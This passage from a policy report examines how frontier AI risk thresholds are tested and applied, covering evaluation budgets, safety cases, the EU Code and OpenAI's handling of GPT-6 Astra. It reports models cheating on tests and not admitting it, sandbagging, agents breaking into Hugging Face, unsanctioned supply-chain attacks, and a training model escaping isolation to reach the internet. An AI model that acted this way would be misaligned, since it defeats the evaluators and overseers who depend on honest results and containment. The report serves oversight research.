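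The smaller budget also distorts the trend. Newer models make better use of extra computation, so for models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% more steeply at the larger budget. That shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A government that relied on the smaller budget would misjudge both what models could do and how long it had to prepare.

If the threshold were eight hours, the same models would fall well below it at one budget and well above it at the other. The threshold therefore has to specify a budget, which should reflect what an attacker could afford. Even then, the result goes out of date as computation gets cheaper. UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets, and is working on a way to find the smallest budget beyond which scores stop rising. More computation does not raise scores on every test. On a test of health questions,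 every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can check whether a program runs but not whether its medical advice is right.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The most serious form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Models can sandbag when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automatic monitor. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that models also do it unprompted. It found no model that wrote of intending to underperform, though in a few cases models recognised that they were in a test and acted differently.

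The search covered only what the models wrote down. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often that happens. Researchers can also train small programs to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but were less accurate when UK AISI tried them on a larger one doing a more complex task. Testers therefore cannot rule out sandbagging, though there is little evidence so far that it has affected results.

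A test that is too easy also gives false reassurance, because two models that solve every task look equally capable even if one could do far more. This could matter under the EU Code, where a developer may treat a new model as similar to an older one partly because it scores no higher on simple tests. A test so hard that every model scores zero would not reveal that one of them had come close.

### When a model cheats

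Cheating makes a high score unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Some agents were supposed to break into a target to find hidden text, but instead searched the internet for the answer, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software for the solution.

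All five models in the study tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of test runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI suspects that the way developers train their models has a large influence. The true rates may be higher because the automatic monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

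Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, because they often took the forbidden action without discussing it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. This review takes time, which is scarce just before a release. Cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

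When an agent cheats on a test, how it cheats matters for the threshold. If it finds the answer on a web page, the result is no evidence that it could attack a hospital, and the institute should not count the task as solved. If it breaks into the testing system, it still has not solved the task, but it has shown that it has real hacking skill and will ignore limits. Evaluators should report such a case separately, because a corrected score of zero would leave out the most important finding.

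### What the institutes have agreed about testing

Institutes developed shared practices by testing models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their report on o1 (US AISI, 2024) already had sections on agent design, the number of attempts, transcript review and the presentation of uncertainty. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a larger exercise on agents, which Britain, Singapore and Japan led in July 2025. The exercise covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

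The Network set out what its members agreed on in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before they run it
- describe it well enough for others to repeat
- decide whether they want the model's best performance or its ordinary performance
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
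- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently

The July guide turned some of this into instructions, such as how to divide tasks into three sets and which records evaluators should keep. But it covered only automatic tests of capability. It left out tests of agents, safeguards, propensities and uplift, which are the tests that thresholds for cyber-attacks and biological weapons depend on most. It also left out the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it closely and still disagree about whether a model that completed one attack in ten had crossed a threshold.

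The members also left five questions open in February. The most important one for thresholds is whether evaluators should always use a risk model. Some already do. Others pointed out that not every evaluation is about risk. General comparisons between models, for example, are not. But testing a model against a threshold does require a risk model, because without one nobody can explain why the threshold is 50% rather than 20%. The other questions were what to do first with limited resources, how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how much to publish.

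In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute has since argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details such as dangerous questions and successful jailbreaks. For the ransomware threshold, an institute could report that a named checkpoint, with its safeguards off and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, completed 44% of the tasks on average over ten attempts. It would also give the likely range, 34% to 54%, and state that staff had removed three solutions obtained by cheating and that the score was still rising when the budget ran out. None of this would help a criminal, and ministers would learn from the last detail that the model's real ability is probably higher than 44%.

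## Acting on the result, and who should decide

In the ransomware example, the institute has reported that the model completed 44% of the hacking tasks, with a likely range of 34% to 54%. The threshold is 50%. Somebody now has to decide whether the developer may release the model, must restrict it or must stop.

### From a score to a decision

The average score is below the threshold, but the developer had agreed to act at 40% to leave room for progress between tests, and the upper end of the range is above 50%. Either reason is enough to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not rule out release, but the developer must have the promised safeguards in place, and somebody must judge the residual risk.

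On the earlier assumptions of 200 attempts a year and $50m lost per success, a model that scores between 44% and 54% adds $220m to $270m of losses a year if it has no safeguards. The government in the example will tolerate up to $250m. Safeguards that limit the model's help to one attempt in five reduce the added loss to between $44m and $54m. If a technique for bypassing the safeguards spread halfway through the year and the developer could not block it, the added loss would be $132m to $162m, still within the limit. But if the release encouraged more gangs and attempts doubled to 400, the added loss would be $288m to $308m even with the safeguards intact.

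These figures support a restricted release. The developer could give the model only to hospitals' security teams, which should not encourage more gangs to attack, and widen access later if the number of attempts stays near 200. If thieves could easily copy the model from the developer's computers, even this would be unwise, and the developer would have to stop work on the model until it had improved its security.

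### The EU's acceptance rule

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU Code of Practice contains the fullest official version of this step. A developer following the Code defines tiers in advance for each systemic risk it has identified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For ransomware, a developer might set tiers at 20%, 40% and 70% of the hacking tasks completed and state which safeguards would make the risk acceptable in each.

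The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and the Code requires it to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people get round the safeguards. The first two possibilities are the reasons for acting on a score of 44%, and the third is the reason for working out what would happen if the safeguards failed halfway through the year.

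The developer may proceed only if every systemic risk is acceptable. A low risk in one area can't offset a high one in another, so a model with excellent protection against biological misuse still fails if its cyber risk is too high. The rule covers development and use as well as release. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to respond, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again.

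The rule's main weakness is that developers choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that fixing the criteria in advance stops a developer from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. A developer can still choose a high tolerance at the start, and two developers could follow the Code faithfully while accepting very different amounts of risk. The Code is stricter about methods. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

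### Safety cases

A developer that wants to release a model above a threshold has to persuade somebody that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other industries do this with a document called a safety case. UK AISI uses the term for a structured argument that training or using an AI system in a particular setting is safe. The setting matters because an argument that a model is safe when only hospital security teams can use it does not hold once the public can use it.

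The writer of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For the restricted release, the main claim might be that the model will add no more than $250m a year to ransomware losses. That depends on several smaller claims:

- Only approved security teams can use the model, as shown by the identity checks and by a failed attempt to get past them.
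- The teams' accounts are hard to steal, as shown by a simulated attack on them.
- If somebody does steal an account, the safeguards limit the help it gives, as shown by outside experts' attempts to get round them.
- The developer would notice misuse within a day, as shown by a drill.

A reviewer can challenge any of these claims separately. If the drill showed that staff took three weeks to notice a stolen account, the last claim would fail, and everybody could see which part of the plan needed work.

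The argument for a model's safety depends on what the model can do. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is unable to cause the harm, and UK AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyber-attacks in November 2024. Once a model crosses the threshold, the argument has to rest on safeguards instead. UK AISI published an example of a safeguards argument, on misuse, in May 2025.

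OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

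A developer that writes its own safety case also has an incentive to choose favourable evidence, so reviewers need evidence from attempts to prove the case wrong. OpenAI plans to get some of this evidence from AI agents that search for ways to make its models misbehave, according to its *How we measure alignment* ("alignment" here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends). These agents have already found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. But the agents belong to OpenAI, so outside reviewers are still needed.

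### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of a developer applying its own highest threshold, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls Critical. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these standards, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

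OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, because in July other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

Four days later OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

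The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have avoided the label by arguing that two are not many, but it did not, although the finding delayed its most important product. Its reading of the definition was cautious but also reasonable, because flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems expose many other systems.

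It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the duty began when OpenAI declared that the threshold had been reached, the company had already specified them, so no halt was required. If it began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company should arguably have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, but it stopped only the work that fell short of its new standards. The definition of the threshold does not settle which reading is right.

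OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added automatic filters, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and monitoring across conversations. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

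OpenAI began a restricted release of Astra on 3 September. It planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, then extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards may mistake other users' legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to security.

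OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests it described, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It promised to publish more of the evidence in a document accompanying the release. An outsider can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but can't tell from the announcement whether another reviewer would have found the remaining risk acceptable.

### What Astra can do and what it tends to do

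A capability threshold concerns what a model can do if asked. An agent with Astra's abilities could also attack somebody without being asked. OpenAI treated this as a second route to severe harm, alongside misuse by criminals.

OpenAI tested for it with a trap based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation where the incident happened and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

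The evaluation that UK AISI published on 28 September, after its own incident, pointed the other way. It simulated an opportunity for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off, so the rates do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

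Both findings can be true. A model that has learned to leave its test environment alone may still attack a software supplier, particularly if its training focused on the failure that had just embarrassed the company. A more capable model may also complete attacks that a weaker one would start and abandon. The British result weakens any safety argument that relies on the trap alone, though it does not prove that releasing Astra was wrong. The result came 25 days after the release began, too late to inform the original decision.

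Thresholds could also cover propensities. For example, a developer might promise not to release an agent widely if it attempts an unsanctioned attack in more than 1% of simulated runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no attempts. The test would still offer weak protection for a widely used product. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks would probably pass, but it would misbehave about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

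The rate also depends on whether a model recognises the test. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in an evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is watching. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But the British and American tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders, so a threshold for propensities should cover several kinds of misbehaviour.

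### Promises to pause

OpenAI's framework still includes a promise to halt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

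The argument for such a change is that a pause by one careful company may not protect anybody. If a less careful rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the public faces the same risk, and the careful company has lost money and influence. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

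The objection is that the leading companies are nearly always close together, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead may never take effect. Each company can also cite the others to justify going ahead. A threshold with such an exception can still trigger safeguards and disclosure, but the public can no longer tell from it what the company will refuse to do.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for thresholds shared by all developers is partly an attempt to solve this problem. RBC-Ukraine reported that cautious companies would not suffer commercially if the same rules bound everyone. This would work only if somebody could check compliance and penalize a company that went ahead anyway. Governments can do both more easily than competitors, who might also break competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

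### Who should draw the line

The argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they know the most about their models. OpenAI's offer to outside assessors in November 2026 shows how much more information a developer has. It included unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An institute that tests a model remotely for a few weeks has almost none of this. Developers can also revise a threshold within days of learning something new, while a legislature may need years.

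Developers also profit from a lenient threshold. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* quotes him and reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. That finding supports outside testing, because the developers had presumably thought their safeguards adequate. It is weaker support for letting governments decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate task.

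Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, and her co-authors argue that thresholds set by developers weaken established safety standards. In aviation or nuclear power, an engineer has to show that a system meets a limit on risk that society has accepted. If an AI company invents both the limit and the method of measuring it, the word "safe" comes to mean only that the company followed its own policy. Ziosi and colleagues also find that new safety practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

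One objection to applying established standards to frontier AI is that they do not fit. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, before frontier models existed. An engineer can specify everything an aircraft's braking system should do and test it against that specification, but nobody can do this for a model that answers questions on any subject. This difficulty is a good reason to develop new methods of measurement, but not to let companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, since that question is much the same whether an aircraft or a model causes them.

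Another reply is that governments have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its own companies to beat another country's, or may want a dangerous capability for its own intelligence agencies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that some preparation for automated AI research is justified, including thresholds for when it is likely to pose severe risks. But they warn against creating a regulator that somebody could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. If a threshold were crossed, they recommend that governments encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

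Governments also have less access, as the dispute over British testing in September 2026 showed. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to recommend a threshold the developer would oppose.

Independent assessors are a possible compromise. The first four to sign agreements with OpenAI are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether the safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These agreements give outsiders much of the knowledge that developers have and institutes lack. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the terms, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors also only examine models and safeguards, so the company still decides how much risk to accept.

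The strongest arguments on each side concern different parts of the decision. Developers' knowledge matters most for designing safeguards and writing the safety case, while setting the tolerated level of harm mostly requires public legitimacy. An assessor that the developer cannot dismiss is best placed to judge whether the safety case shows that harm will stay within that level. For the ransomware model, ministers would set the $250m limit, the developer would argue that its restricted release stays below it, and an institute with full access would accept or reject the argument. No country has all of this in place for frontier models. Britain and the US have institutes that test models but don't make the decision, and the EU has an office with powers over developers, but the developers still set their own tolerance for harm.

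### What state laws add

American states have so far let companies set their own thresholds but required them to publish and follow those thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

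The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that does not follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. That is a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though the publicity may hurt more. The duty to explain changes to the framework may be more valuable than the penalty, because it helps outsiders judge whether the company had a good reason for them.

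It also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because the most specific framework carries the most legal risk unless the state also sets a minimum standard. For example, a company that promises to stop at a score of 50% can break the law by continuing, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break.

Companies may also end up with more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's law and the EU Code, and covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyber-attacks. The older Preparedness Framework also remains in force. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal compute thresholds. A statement that a model is below "the threshold" is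 therefore ambiguous unless it names the framework.

Before these laws, companies published their safety policies voluntarily, and not all of them did. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts only twelve companies with published policies by December 2025.

### Thresholds for training and internal use

Most of the decisions described so far concern release, but a model can cause harm before then. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways: employees may misuse the model, someone may steal it, or it may take harmful actions by itself. If the only threshold applies at release, all three can happen while the company is fully compliant.

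The events of 2026 made this theoretical worry a practical one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) named the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. UK AISI's voluntary best-practice plans of 12 October are partly based on the same concern about dangers during development.

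OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each stage needs a different decision:

| Stage | Main dangers | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | The model escapes its test environment, or thieves copy it | Whether to start, continue or resume a training run |
| Internal deployment | The model misuses the access that employees give it | Which company systems it may reach, and under what monitoring |
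| External deployment | Customers misuse it, or it causes harm while working for them | Who may use which capabilities |

OpenAI now trains frontier models inside several layers of isolation, without access to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

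Isolation alone has already failed once. On 20 September a model in training used a mistake in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which may matter more. In UK AISI's incident, the agents had been acting before anybody saw the alert.

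Internal deployment can be riskier than training, because employees may give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A customer's agent seldom has as much access to the systems that build the next model. OpenAI has described a model designed for long tasks that took actions against its users' wishes during internal use. The company restored access only after adding a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

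A threshold for internal use could work like the one for release, but it would control what the model can access. At a score of 20%, the company might let the ransomware model work on isolated copies of software. At 40%, the model could access the company's real network only under continuous monitoring, and the monitor would first have to catch a set number of staged attacks. UK AISI has begun this kind of work by testing frontier companies' internal monitors for weaknesses.

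SB 53 requires large developers to consider catastrophic risk before using a model extensively inside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The EU Code's acceptance rule also applies during development. Neither the state nor the EU sets the thresholds.

On 16 October 2026 three US federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The US centre helped write them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should do a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only when their leaders are satisfied. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security.

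This places the decision early enough to prevent harm during training, but leaves it with the people who most want the run to continue. They are also the only people who can stop it quickly. Outside assessors would need to be present during the run to have any influence. One of METR's two assessments at OpenAI will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. For most other training runs, an institute will learn of a problem only if the developer reports it.
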